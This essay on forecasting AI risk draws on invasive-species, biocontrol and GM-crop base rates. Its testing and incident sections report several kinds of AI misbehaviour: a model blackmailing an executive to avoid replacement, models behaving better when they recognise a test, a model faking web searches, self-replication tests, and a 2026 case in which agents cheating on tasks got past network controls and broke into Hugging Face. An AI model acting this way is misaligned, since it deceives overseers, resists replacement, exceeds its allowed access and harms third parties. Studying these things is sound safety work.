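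In *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, Suckling and Sforza (2014) reviewed the 512 species, almost all insects, that people had released to control weeds. They found that 43 (8.4%) had damaged plants other than their targets. For 39 of these, the damage was minimal or minor, and no plant population had a lasting decline. The other four (0.8% of the 512) did serious harm, meaning they reduced populations of non-target plants.

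Both percentages are shares of all species released, including those that never established, so multiplying them by an establishment rate would count the failures twice. If 71% of species establish, as Schwarzländer and colleagues found for weed control agents, the serious share among established species is 0.8% divided by 0.71, or about 1.1%. Multiplying 0.8% by 71% would wrongly give 0.6%.

Suckling and Sforza note that 8.4% and 0.8% resemble the 10% and 1% of the tens rule. This is probably a coincidence, because the 8.4% measures any unintended damage, while the 10% measures establishment. The 0.8% is also based on only four cases, so chance alone would make anything from about 0.2% to 2% plausible. Researchers have rarely checked for damage after a release, although Suckling and Sforza think researchers would probably have noticed most serious cases.

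It is hard to tell how much testing contributed to this good record. The 0.8% is far below the 6% of introduced plant species that do significant harm, but an insect that eats only thistles would probably be safer than most introduced species even without testing. The failures are more informative because they show what tests can miss.

All four harmful species attacked plants in the same genus as the weed they were released to control, and Suckling and Sforza judge that researchers could have predicted the damage. One was a weevil released against thistles in North America in 1969. Tests had shown that it was safe for crops, but officials cared little about native thistles, which it went on to attack. People released the cactus moth on Caribbean islands to control cacti, but it caused its worst damage after it reached Florida, where it threatens a rare native cactus.

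In New Zealand, researchers tested one population of a moth that feeds on gorse but released a mixture of two populations with different diets. The effects on other plants were small. New Zealand now requires released insects to come only from tested sources.

Tests can also make an insect look more dangerous than it is. Caged insects usually accept more kinds of plant than they eat in the field, so a strict reading of the results could keep out safe and useful species.

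### What AI tests measure

Tests of AI models before release are more like host-specificity tests than like the Australian questionnaire, because developers and outside evaluators mostly put the model in a situation and watch what it does. The questionnaire covers a plant's history in other countries, and a new version of a model has no such history. The behaviour of earlier versions gives some guidance, much as a plant gets a worse score if its close relatives are weeds.

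Capability tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous when it tries. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, comes closest to testing for AI establishment. It divides self-replication into 20 groups of tasks, such as obtaining computing power and copying model weights. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups. The models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. Much more capable models have appeared since, so these scores from early 2025 don't show the limit of what current models can do.

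If a model fails a capability test, that is weaker evidence of what it can do than a pass would be, because someone may later give it better tools or instructions. A test on a few agents can also miss what a larger group could do, as Crawley and Tanaka warn.

Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave models control of a fictional company's email account. In one version, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of trials. The researchers had designed the situation to leave few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use. The result shows that the behaviour is possible, but the 96% doesn't estimate how often it happens after release. Similarly, a hungry caged insect may eat a plant it would ignore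 in a field.

### Whether the results predict behaviour after release

Nobody has published figures for AI like the 90% and 70% for plants. To calculate them, researchers would have to compare test results with known outcomes for many model versions, including dangerous ones. Few models have done serious harm, and developers often change a model in response to its tests, so the version they release isn't quite the one they tested.

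The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explains that its standard evaluations had looked good and that it had no specific test for this behaviour, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. As with the thistle weevil, the tests were favourable but didn't cover the harm that followed.

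More realistic tests may do better. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described testing how a new model would respond in past conversations, with identifying details removed. They found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. This suggests the method can catch common faults, but a sample of ordinary conversations is unlikely to contain the rare situations in which an agent might escape.

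### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a plant assessed by a botanist, a model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, and it may then behave better than it would in real use.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. This shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they act on that recognition.

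Other experiments suggest that some models behave better when they think they are being tested. In a variant of the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 first considered whether the situation was real. It blackmailed in 55% of the trials in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. The two groups of trials might have differed in other ways. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides stronger evidence. The researchers increased and decreased how far a model's reasoning treated the situation as a test, and found that greater awareness of testing reduced covert misbehaviour.

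Testing can lose most of its benefit when dangerous models recognise the test and behave well during it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 model versions are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous versions that don't recognise it and passes 70% of safe ones. If half of the dangerous versions recognise the test and behave well, the test catches nine instead of 18. The other 11 pass along with 686 safe versions, so 1.6% of the versions that pass are dangerous, only slightly below the original 2%.

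Among plants, the closest parallel to a model that behaves differently when tested is crop mimicry. After many generations of weeding by hand, a kind of barnyard grass came to look so much like rice that farmers overlooked it. This happened because farmers pulled up the plants that looked different, not because individual plants changed their appearance when a farmer came near. Developers could produce a similar effect by retraining a model until it passes, which may favour versions that behave well only in tests.

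### How large a correction to make

A forecaster should correct for testing only once, on the rate for the whole path from introduction to harm. If that rate comes from unscreened plants, the forecaster can multiply it by (1 − s)/c. This factor is about 0.14 if AI tests work as well as the Australian system, about 0.8 if half of the dangerous versions recognise the tests, and 1 if the tests can't distinguish dangerous versions from safe ones. For dangerous behaviour that a model might hide, a value near 1 is safer until someone measures how well the tests work. The 0.8% rate for weed control agents needs no correction because most of those species had already been tested.

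Any value below 1 also assumes that developers hold back the versions that fail, which they don't always do. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because its tests could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons. The forecast for such a version depends on how well the safeguards work, since the test did not prevent its release.

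## Testing the method on genetically modified crops

In the early 1990s, ecologists used the record of introduced species to forecast how genetically modified crops would behave. Farmers began planting these crops on a large scale a few years later, so we can compare the forecasts with what happened. The comparison is useful for AI because modified crops, like AI systems, are designed products that companies test and then release in large numbers.

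### The debate over introduced species as a model

In the 1970s, some people feared that an engineered microbe would escape from a laboratory and cause a global disaster. Defenders of the technology replied that engineered organisms were like maize or yoghurt cultures, which can't survive without people. The ecologist Philip Regal recounts this debate in *The true meaning of 'exotic species' as a model* (1993) and accepts that the comparison suited the feeble laboratory strains of the time. But by about 1984 it was clear that companies would soon engineer organisms to live in the wild. Frances Sharples had already proposed introduced species as a better model for such organisms in a study for the US Environmental Protection Agency.

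The microbiologist Winston Brill argued in *Science* in 1985 that the risk was small. He wrote that breeders had long moved genes between plants without much trouble, and that a plant needs many genes working together to be a weed, so adding a few known genes to a crop was unlikely to produce one. Critics worried more about the crop's relatives than about the crop itself. Ellstrand (2018), in *“Born to Run”? Not Necessarily*, quotes a 1985 warning that the greatest environmental risk was probably "the sexual transfer of genes to a weedy species".

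Tiedje, Colwell and colleagues (1989) took a middle position in *The planned introduction of genetically engineered organisms*. They supported developing environmentally sound products, but argued that an organism engineered to thrive in a new habitat, region or season is in effect an introduced one, even if its species is native. By then, most scientists agreed that regulators should assess modified plants case by case, considering the gene, the plant and the place together, according to Andow and Zwahlen (2006) in *Assessing environmental risks of transgenic plants*.

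### What Regal thought the model predicts

Regal complains that many people in biotechnology knew only a "myth" of the model, in which any engineered organism could easily become the next kudzu. The model he defends makes five milder predictions:

- Most engineered organisms will fail to establish, because most projects are small and local conditions rarely suit a newcomer.
- About 90% of those that establish will be harmless.
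- Most of the remaining 10% will cause only subtle problems.
- A small but significant share of the problem cases could be enormously expensive.
- The odds depend on the organism's biology, so regulators should examine each one.

The last prediction limits how far the other four can be used as base rates. Regal compares a regulator to a doctor, who knows that most aches are harmless but still has to examine the patient. He also applies the model only to organisms that can compete in the wild. Using it for maize, which can't scatter its seeds because they stay on the cob, would overestimate the risk.

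Some critics thought the model overestimated the risk for hardier organisms too. A 1988 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that an engineered organism brings one to ten new genes into a habitat, while an introduced species brings 4,000 to more than 20,000. Regal replied that one gene is enough if it removes whatever was limiting the population. Ecologists widely believed, for example, that European carp became a problem in the United States because they tolerate water with little oxygen. If so, engineering that tolerance into a native fish could do similar damage.

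The evidence for this reply was mixed. Ecologists disagreed about whether tilapia, an African fish, had spread in Florida because it tolerates warm, stale water or because it breeds all year. In 1989 the US National Research Council found that most outbreaks of introduced species seemed to involve several traits, although one or a few traits had been decisive in some plants.

Regal was more worried that the model would underestimate the risk. A modified native plant is already adapted to the local soil, weather and diseases, so it should establish more often than a foreign one. A new kind of organism, such as a highly competitive bacterium that produces methane, might also do more damage than any introduced species has.

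He gave little weight to the good record of the several hundred field releases that regulators had approved by 1993. Most involved domesticated plants with traits that gave no advantage in the wild, grown in small plots that companies had set up to answer commercial questions.

The alarming version of the model still appeared in 2001, when *Ecology of Transgenic Crops*, in American Scientist, compared the release of organisms with new traits to the introduction of foreign species, with kudzu and purple loosestrife as examples. Regal had named the same two plants when describing the myth.

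### Williamson's forecasts

Mark Williamson, the ecologist behind the tens rule, applied it to modified organisms in 1993. He expected most of them to have little ecological effect and a few to do serious damage. He argued that small genetic changes can have large ecological effects and that biologists were poor at predicting which plants would become weeds, so he recommended field trials and monitoring.

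His 1994 forecast was more specific. He expected almost all modified plants to occur in the wild at least casually, meaning without forming lasting populations. He expected more than 10% to establish and about 10% of those to become pests, which implies that more than 1% of modified plants would become pests.

Williamson reached these figures by adjusting the tens rule to fit how often crops have grown wild in Britain. Crops escape and establish more often than the average imported plant, probably for the same reasons other deliberate introductions do well, and because farmers spill seed on the way to market. He kept the rule's 10% for the share of established plants that become pests.

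The two ecologists could both be right about establishment, although they seem to disagree. Regal, who expected the vast majority to fail, was counting projects, most of them small trials, while Williamson's comparison was with whole crops that farmers grow every year.

### What happened to the crops

Ellstrand collected 14 well-documented cases of modified plants growing without human care, covering more than a thousand populations. The clearest escape is creeping bentgrass, a golf-course grass companies had engineered to survive the weedkiller glyphosate. Pollen and a single windstorm carried the new gene out of field trials in Oregon, more than a decade before the US government cleared the grass for general use. Hundreds of resistant plants now grow outside the trial sites, and they are still spreading. They are a nuisance in irrigation canals, where glyphosate was the only weedkiller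 regulators allowed until 2017.

Canola, a type of oilseed rape, has escaped in far greater numbers. Schafer, Ross and colleagues (2011), in *The Establishment of Genetically Engineered Canola Populations in the U.S*, stopped every five miles along major roads in North Dakota in 2010 and found canola at 288 of 634 sites. They tested one plant from each of the 288 sites, and 231 (80%) were modified to resist glyphosate or another weedkiller, glufosinate. Two plants resisted both, a combination that no company sold, so modified varieties must have crossed with each other. The roadside plants flowered about four weeks before the crop, which suggests that they grew from seed already in the soil and not from that season's spills.

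*Persistence of genetically engineered canola populations in the U.S.* (Travers, Bishop and Sagers, 2024) reports a repeat of the survey in 2021. Canola grew at 42% of sites, compared with 45% in 2010. The number of plants had fallen by about half, even though farmers were growing about 26% more canola. A severe drought may explain the decline.

The two surveys don't show whether these populations can sustain themselves. Between the surveys, glufosinate resistance rose from about 40% of tested plants to 67%, while glyphosate resistance fell from 41% to 10% or less. Farmers seem to have made the same switch from glyphosate-resistant to glufosinate-resistant canola, so fresh seed from trucks may be replacing short-lived roadside populations. But 24% of the roadside plants in 2021 had neither resistance gene, although only about 5% of the canola in fields is unmodified. Some roadside populations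 may therefore be old, or may have lost the gene.

Ellstrand counts roadside populations as persistent even if spilled seed sustains them. North Dakota's canola might not meet the stricter definition of establishment, which excludes further human help. Canola in general probably does, because Travers and colleagues cite evidence of self-sustaining populations in 14 countries, although not all of those plants are genetically modified.

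In Mexico, trucks carrying cottonseed for animal feed spilled modified seed, and plants with the new genes now grow in four regions that have wild or half-wild cotton. Genetic evidence shows that they have persisted for several generations. The table gives the main results for the ten crops that Ellstrand discusses in detail, counting the two species of oilseed rape as one.

| Crop | Modified plants outside cultivation | Recorded harm |
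|---|---|---|
| Oilseed rape (including canola) | Persistent in several countries | Significant weed in parts of Canada, local weed in Argentina |
| Creeping bentgrass | Persistent and spreading in Oregon | Weed of irrigation canals |
| Cotton | Persistent in Mexico | None |
| Alfalfa | Persistent at more than 100 roadside sites in the western United States | None |
| Papaya | 22% of the feral plants sampled on two Hawaiian islands | None |
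| Maize | Short-lived plants from spilled or leftover seed | None lasting |
| Wheat | A few plants in one field in each of three US states | None |
| Soybean, squash and sugar beet | None found | None |

### Counting by crop and by approved line

Williamson's forecast did fairly well when counted by crop. Seven of the ten crops (70%) grew outside cultivation at least briefly, somewhat short of the "almost all" he forecast. Five (50%) formed persistent populations, which fits his forecast of more than 10% but not the unadjusted tens rule. If each crop had only a 10% chance of establishing, five or more of the ten would establish about once in 600 tries. Adjusting the rule with the record of British crops clearly improved it, although "more than 10%" is an easy forecast to meet.

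Two of the five established crops became pests, which is 40% rather than the forecast 10%. This is weak evidence against the forecast, because a true rate of 10% would still give an 8% chance of two or more pests among five crops.

Regulators usually approve modified crops by line, meaning the descendants of one plant with a particular inserted gene or set of genes, and they have approved several hundred lines. Ellstrand's persistent populations include only seven combinations of crop and trait, such as glyphosate-resistant alfalfa. If the total is 400 lines and each combination represents one line, the establishment rate is about 2%, and Williamson's forecast looks much too high. Some combinations surely include several lines, but even with three lines each, the rate would be only about 5%.

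| | Forecast | By crop | By line, assuming 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | More than 10% | 5 of 10 (50%) | 7 of 400 (2%) |
| Pests among those established | About 10% | 2 of 5 (40%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| Pests among all | More than 1% | 2 of 10 (20%) | 3 of 400 (0.8%) |

Counted by line, the overall share of pests is close to 1%, but only because the errors at the two steps nearly cancel out. A forecaster who checked only the final figure would wrongly conclude that the rule had worked.

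The 50% figure is probably too high, because Ellstrand's ten crops leave out modified plants that have attracted less attention, such as poplar and eggplant. The several hundred lines behind the 2% figure include many that farmers have hardly grown or that governments approved only as imported food, so that figure is probably too low. Lines of one crop are also far from independent, since they share seed size, pollination and most of their genes, so the crop is the better unit for predicting whether a modified plant will establish. A prediction of harm also has to specify the place, since modified oilseed rape is a weed in parts of Canada but has caused no recorded harm at more than 400 roadside sites in Japan.

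### Invading crops, spreading genes and resistant weeds

These counts combine two outcomes. Raybould and Gray (1993), in *Genetically Modified Crops and Hybridization with Wild Relatives*, distinguished the spread of a modified crop from the spread of its genes through crosses with wild relatives. Canola along a North Dakota highway is an example of the crop itself spreading. In Mexico, cotton grew wild long before modified seed arrived, so the main change there was an existing population acquiring new genes. Hawaii's feral papayas also predate the modified crop. A count of only the crops that founded new populations would therefore be lower than five.

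An invasion rate applies only to the spread of the crop, not to the spread of a gene through an existing population, which depends mainly on how often the gene arrives and whether it helps the plants that carry it. In Hawaii, a virus was wiping out papayas, so a gene for resistance was a great advantage. Modified squash also resists viruses, but those viruses do little harm to wild squash, and nobody has found the gene in wild plants. *Risk assessment of outcrossing of transgenic brassica*, a 1999 conference paper, reports that in Canadian and European trials a gene for surviving a weedkiller gave oilseed rape no competitive advantage unless somebody sprayed that weedkiller.

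Modified crops have also caused weed problems without the crop or its genes escaping. When farmers plant glyphosate-resistant crops, they can spray glyphosate over the whole field. Repeated spraying kills most weeds but spares the few that are resistant, and these multiply. Travers and colleagues report that 17 weed species in the United States now resist glyphosate, compared with three for glufosinate. Resistant weeds are probably the most widespread weed problem connected with modified crops, and counting escaped plants would not have predicted them.

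| Outcome | Example | Does an invasion rate predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| The crop forms wild populations | Canola along roads | Yes, if the unit is clear |
| The gene enters existing wild populations | Cotton in Mexico | No |
| Use of the crop creates resistant weeds | 17 glyphosate-resistant species in the United States | No |

Williamson's percentages were about plants establishing and becoming pests, so the resistant weeds should not count as a failure of the forecast, but they show how much harm such a forecast can leave out.

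### How much one test can show

The crop record shows that an invasion rate can give a roughly correct forecast for a designed organism, at least when the forecaster adjusts it using a close comparison. But the comparison may account for most of the accuracy. Ellstrand concludes that crops already known to grow wild will do so with or without engineered genes. The establishment rate for modified crops may therefore reflect the traits of canola and alfalfa more than the effects of genetic engineering.

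Design had a clearer effect on harm. Ellstrand finds that escaped modified crops have caused problems somewhat more often than escaped conventional ones, probably because the troublesome plants resist weedkillers. The resistance matters more than how the plant acquired it. In Brazil, weedy rice became resistant by crossing with rice that had been bred for resistance without genetic engineering. A rate averaged over all modified crops would hide the difference between a trait like this and one with no use in the wild.

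Ten crops are too few to estimate a precise rate. If they were a random sample, the true establishment rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. A sample this small also provides little evidence about rare disasters, including the enormously expensive cases in Regal's fourth prediction. If each modified crop had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, there would be a 90% chance of seeing none among ten. Regulation may also have lowered the rates, since companies had to describe how they would contain their trials and some risky plants never reached the market.

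Regal's case-by-case approach did well where he made a definite judgement. He treated maize as too dependent on people to invade, and modified maize has not formed lasting populations. He also warned that adding strong defences against insects and viruses to a vigorous forage grass could create a serious weed. Bentgrass is a lawn grass with a different trait, but its escape fits the general concern about hardy plants.

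Ellstrand turns this approach into a list of warning signs. Persistent modified plants tend to belong to species that already grew wild, drop some seed before harvest, have small or easily scattered seeds, send pollen a kilometre or more, and live for several years. Their new trait also tends to help the plant or at least not harm it. The cases that the list explains can't test it, because Ellstrand drew the list from them. But he names other species whose modified forms might turn up in the wild next, including black poplar, Kentucky bluegrass and eggplant. He expects at least one of these species to pass its new genes to a wild-growing population if people grow enough of the modified plants, though this could take decades.

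## Calculating a rate for AI agents

Freitas-Groff's 2023 collection seems to be the fullest published attempt to work out a base rate for AI catastrophe. It estimates how likely superhuman AGI is to cause human extinction, and three of its figures are based on invasive mammals. Unlike the forecasts for modified crops, none of the three is a rate per introduction, so a forecaster who wants that kind of rate for AI has to calculate it separately.

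### Invasive mammals in an estimate of human extinction

Freitas-Groff uses six reference classes: known threats such as asteroids, earlier inventions, defective products, AI incidents, governments and companies, and the arrival of a species far more capable than its neighbours. The last class gets the most weight, partly because many arguments about AGI already compare it with the rise of humans. Invasive mammals belong in this class because they suddenly bring new abilities to an ecosystem, even if they aren't especially intelligent. The three figures are:

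- Each introduced mammal predator raises a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.58 percentage points.
- Each introduced mammal herbivore doesn't raise it at all.
- Each invasive mammal species eventually wipes out about 0.31% of other species, which is the midpoint of a low and a high projection.

The first two figures come from Blackburn and colleagues' comparison of 220 islands, which counted a bird species as lost when it had disappeared from an island, even if it survived elsewhere. The 0.58% is therefore a rate of local loss, and covers only predators that had already established. It is also an average across very different islands. According to *Past and estimated future impact of invasive alien mammals*, the risk to island animals depends on the invader, the kind of native animal, the island's size and rainfall, and whether people live there.

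The right rate for AI agents depends on how they would do harm. Freitas-Groff sets aside the objection that AGI might not hunt or infect people, arguing that predation and disease are just two ways of using an ecosystem without regard for the other species in it. But goats use an island that way too, and the herbivore figure of zero implies that they don't add to bird extinctions. Pyšek and colleagues likewise report that alien predators are far more likely than alien competitors to wipe out native species. If AI agents mostly competed with people for resources, the predator figure would probably be too high for them.

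Invasive mammals have little influence on the result, because 14 of the 17 figures for extinctions over a species' whole lifetime start from what humans have done to other animals. Freitas-Groff knows of no other primate that has caused extinctions. The method therefore estimates the effect of an intelligent species in general by dividing the human figure by the number of great ape species (eight) or primate species (450).

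| Species lost | Humans | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large animals, soon after humans arrived | 50% | 6.3% | 0.11% |
| Large and medium-sized mammals, soon after humans arrived | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammals, projected over the next 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

If all 17 figures were weighted equally, the three for invasive mammals would make up less than 0.5% of the sum. Those three average 0.3%.

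For the first 50 years after AGI arrives, the arithmetic mean for this class is 6.7% and the geometric mean of the odds is 0.5%. (The body of the document gives 8.2% and 0.9%, a similar gap.) The largest figures dominate the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean multiplies the odds together and takes a root, so very small figures pull it down sharply. For the three figures in the table's top row, the arithmetic mean is 18.8% and the geometric mean is 4.0%. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next lowest figure.

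If exactly one of the figures is the right probability for AGI and nobody knows which, their arithmetic mean is the correct overall probability. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, objects that means are misleading when the probabilities in a chain are uncertain by several orders of magnitude, and prefers to show the whole range of results. Both views are reasonable, but neither the choice of average nor the data on invasive mammals settles whether AGI is more like humans or a typical primate.

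The 50-year figures also depend on how fast AGI would act. Freitas-Groff assumes that the invasive mammals had been on their islands for about 200 years and caused extinctions at a constant rate. If AGI acted at the same pace, only a quarter of the 0.58%, or about 0.15%, would fall within 50 years. If time should instead be measured by the amount of computation, the full effect would come within ten years.

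Freitas-Groff later discussed a closer comparison, the human genus, in replies to readers. Of its roughly 18 species, one, the Neanderthals, may have died out because of modern humans, which would be a rate of about 6%. The estimate leaves this case out because climate change may have been the cause. Freitas-Groff also said that their own final probabilities were higher than these base rates.

### Steinhardt's analysis and later estimates

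In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt uses invasive species to explain extinctions. Most predators don't wipe out their prey, because prey evolve defences and a predator that eats nearly all of its only food starves. A predator therefore usually causes an extinction only if the prey aren't adapted to it and it can live on something else as they disappear. Steinhardt argues that AI meets the first condition because people aren't adapted to it. But AI agents that depend on people for electricity and computers don't meet the second.

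The post also sorts about 780 endangered species by their main threat. Invasive species, including diseases, are the main threat to about 250 of them (32%), and habitat destruction is the main threat to about 360. The 32% is a share of endangered species, so it doesn't measure how often an invader endangers another species.

Steinhardt's forecast is instead based on the history of wars, famines and epidemics, which implies about a 5% chance that some event will kill at least 10% of the world's population within 25 years. Steinhardt expects AI to add another ten percentage points, but this is a personal judgement and isn't derived from invasions.

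Estimates from 2025 and 2026 also rely mostly on judgement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers between 0% and 70%. Language models that answered the same question averaged 10.2% and varied much less, but their agreement isn't strong evidence for 10%, because they learned from much of the same writing.

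*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) says that no historical precedents or close analogies exist from which to infer the probability of AI doom. Instead, it chooses values for four component probabilities to roughly reproduce the views of well-known forecasters, and the results range from 0.01% to 73%. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* also argues that no suitable reference class exists.

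Other forecasters have asked about harms that are easier to measure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts predicted that losses from cybercrime by 2031 would be about 52% higher if AI progressed rapidly than if it progressed slowly. None of these estimates is based on the share of introduced species that establish or do harm.

### Three illustrative chains

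The counts of introduced species allow three simple calculations. They are only illustrations, because none of the rates in them comes from AI.

| | Tens rule | Vertebrates | Tested releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 10% × 10% | 50% × 50% for spread, 50% × 14% for harm | 71% × 1.1% |
| Result | 1% do harm | 25% spread, 7% do harm | 0.8% do harm |
| Unit | One species living wild in a new region | One species moved between Europe and North America | One species released to control weeds |
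| Time span | From introduction to the date of the count | From introduction to the date of the count | From release to a 2014 review, over a century for the oldest |
| Meaning of harm | The species becomes a pest | The species has a documented negative impact | The species reduces populations of plants other than its target |

Williamson defined the second 10% in the tens rule as the share of established species that become pests. Under that definition, the rule already includes harm, so the calculation doesn't need a separate step for it.

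The vertebrate chain needs a step for harm, because 25% is only the share of introduced species that establish and spread. In the IPBES assessment, about 14% of established alien vertebrates have spread and have documented negative impacts. This is a share of established species, so it replaces the second 50% instead of being multiplied by it. The 14% is a worldwide figure, which may be too high for one continent, but the assessment counts unstudied species as harmless, which biases the figure downward.

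The 7% covers documented harm of any kind. For severe harm, the best available guess is that 3% to 5% of established alien bird species have wiped out a native species, at least locally. If other vertebrates resemble birds, about 1.5% to 2.5% of introduced vertebrate species do harm that severe.

The 0.8% rate for tested releases comes from Suckling and Sforza's review and already accounts for establishment, testing and harm. The table splits it into two steps only to show its origin.

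A forecaster can apply any of these rates to AI by treating one model version in one kind of setting as one release. Harm means Moderate or worse on the illustrative scale for AI, where Moderate means that some organisation does its job measurably less well. Because the rates cover long time spans, they are better suited to a version whose weights people can download and keep than to one that its developer soon retires.

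The tens rule is the most natural starting point of the three, because its 10% for establishment is close to the rates for insects and imported cage birds. The vertebrate rate is better treated as an upper limit. Insects released to control weeds are a less close analogue, because people want those insects to live in the wild and don't want AI models to do the equivalent.

### From one release to 200

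The table compares the chance of at least one success when releases are independent, given by the earlier formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, with the chance when all releases succeed or fail together. It also includes an intermediate case of ten independent groups of 20 releases. The releases within each group succeed or fail together, perhaps because they share a training method.

| Chain | 1 release | 20, independent | 200, independent | 200, in ten linked groups | 20 or 200, all linked |
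|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tens rule | 1% | 18% | 87% | 10% | 1% |
| Vertebrates, harm | 7% | 77% | Almost 100% | 52% | 7% |
| Vertebrates, spread only | 25% | 99.7% | Almost 100% | 94% | 25% |
| Tested releases | 0.8% | 15% | 80% | 8% | 0.8% |

For a single release, the choice of chain matters most among these assumptions, since the rate of harm ranges from 0.8% to 7%. For 200 releases, whether the releases are independent matters far more. Under the tens rule, assuming independence raises the chance of harm from 1% to 87%. If the releases are independent, switching from tested insects to vertebrates only raises the chance from 80% to almost 100%.

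Correcting the tens rule for testing and for the receiving system also changes the result less than the assumption of independence does. Testing might multiply the 1% rate by about 0.14 to 1, and the receiving system might multiply it by 0.4 to 2. Together they give a rate of 0.06% to 2% per release, or an 11% to 98% chance of at least one case in 200 independent releases.

Freitas-Groff found a similar effect with other data. Treating each AI company, patent or publication as an independent source of risk raised the estimate of extinction risk by one or two orders of magnitude. Freitas-Groff also reports that 0.034% of AI companies founded since 1982 had a "critical" incident, such as one that killed or nearly killed many people. If the same number of companies each independently had that chance of an incident, the probability of at least one would be 99.3%.

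The case with ten linked groups is probably more realistic than either extreme, because versions from the same developer have more in common than versions from different developers.

Even the figures for independent releases may be too low if releases make one another more dangerous. Ricciardi (2026), in *Do globally increasing invasion rates threaten ecosystem sustainability?*, reports that ecosystems with more established alien species are more likely to contain at least one that causes a major disruption. Having more species would produce this pattern even if they didn't interact, but alien species can also worsen one another's effects. Ricciardi says it isn't clear how often that happens compared with how often their effects add up or partly cancel out.

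AI agents might interact more directly. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, a group below the population threshold could begin to grow if it joined other groups. No fixed value of p would then be right for both one release and 200.

### From ecological harm to human catastrophe

The 87% is the chance that at least one of 200 releases does some harm, not that it causes human extinction. Suppose a predator establishes on an island with 50 native bird species and gives each an independent 0.58% chance of disappearing. The chance that at least one species disappears is about 25%, much higher than the chance for any particular species. Lists of harmful invaders record damage to any native species, while a forecast of human extinction is about one particular species. Humans also live almost everywhere, so losing them from one region would be more like losing a bird species from one of its many islands.

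None of the more than 37,000 alien species that have established somewhere has caused human extinction. This is weaker evidence of a low extinction risk than it seems, because nobody would be left to record an extinction if one had happened. Freitas-Groff notes the same problem with estimates of natural risks such as asteroids.

Alien diseases come closest to a catastrophe for people. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* notes that disease caused most of the deaths during the European colonisation of the Americas. But the rates in the three chains come from plants, vertebrates and insects, not diseases.

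Loss of control is even harder to find in the record. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines it as AI systems coming to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". This includes cases where people gradually hand over control and cases where AI systems resist them.

People have already lost control of many alien species in a narrow sense. Nobody can remove every kudzu vine from the southeastern United States, but people still run the farms and governments there. Establishment rates might help estimate the chance that an AI population becomes similarly impossible to shut down fully while people stay in charge of everything else. They can't help estimate how often such a population would go on to take over decisions about the economy or the government, because no alien species has ever done that.

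Freitas-Groff's own figures have the same gap. To estimate how much AGI might control, Freitas-Groff uses humans' share of land and living matter, the decline of wildlife, the power of governments and companies, the effects of past inventions, and forecasts of automation. None of these estimates uses data on invasive mammals. Freitas-Groff also points out that AI could control many resources while people still decided what it did with them.

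A forecaster who starts from one of the three chains therefore needs another factor:

P(catastrophe through this path) = P(at least one harmful release) × P(catastrophe | at least one harmful release)

If the first factor is 87%, the result is 8.7% when the second factor is one in ten and about 0.0009% when it is one in 100,000. The invasion record gives no reason to prefer either value. The AI researchers' median of 5% can't be used as the second factor because it is an estimate of the whole risk, so multiplying it by 87% would count the earlier steps twice.

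*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different way to estimate risks that nobody has observed. Analysts would systematically write and refine catastrophe scenarios to give themselves a fuller set of events to assign probabilities to. These scenarios could at least describe the steps that would have to occur between an organisation losing its records and people losing control of a country, although the probability of each step would still be largely a matter of judgement.

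## Comparing the estimate with the record of released AI agents

If the tens rule held for AI, about one model release in ten would lead to an AI establishing itself, and about one in 100 would lead to harm. By late 2026, AI agents had acted outside their permitted systems many times, but Sourbut still treated full escape as hypothetical that October. In the same month, Crawley and Tanaka described runaway growth of an AI population as something nobody had yet observed.

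### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents looking for a way to cheat got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a model it used only for internal research did most of this, but copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

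METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents shared a message board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI says in its technical report that agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

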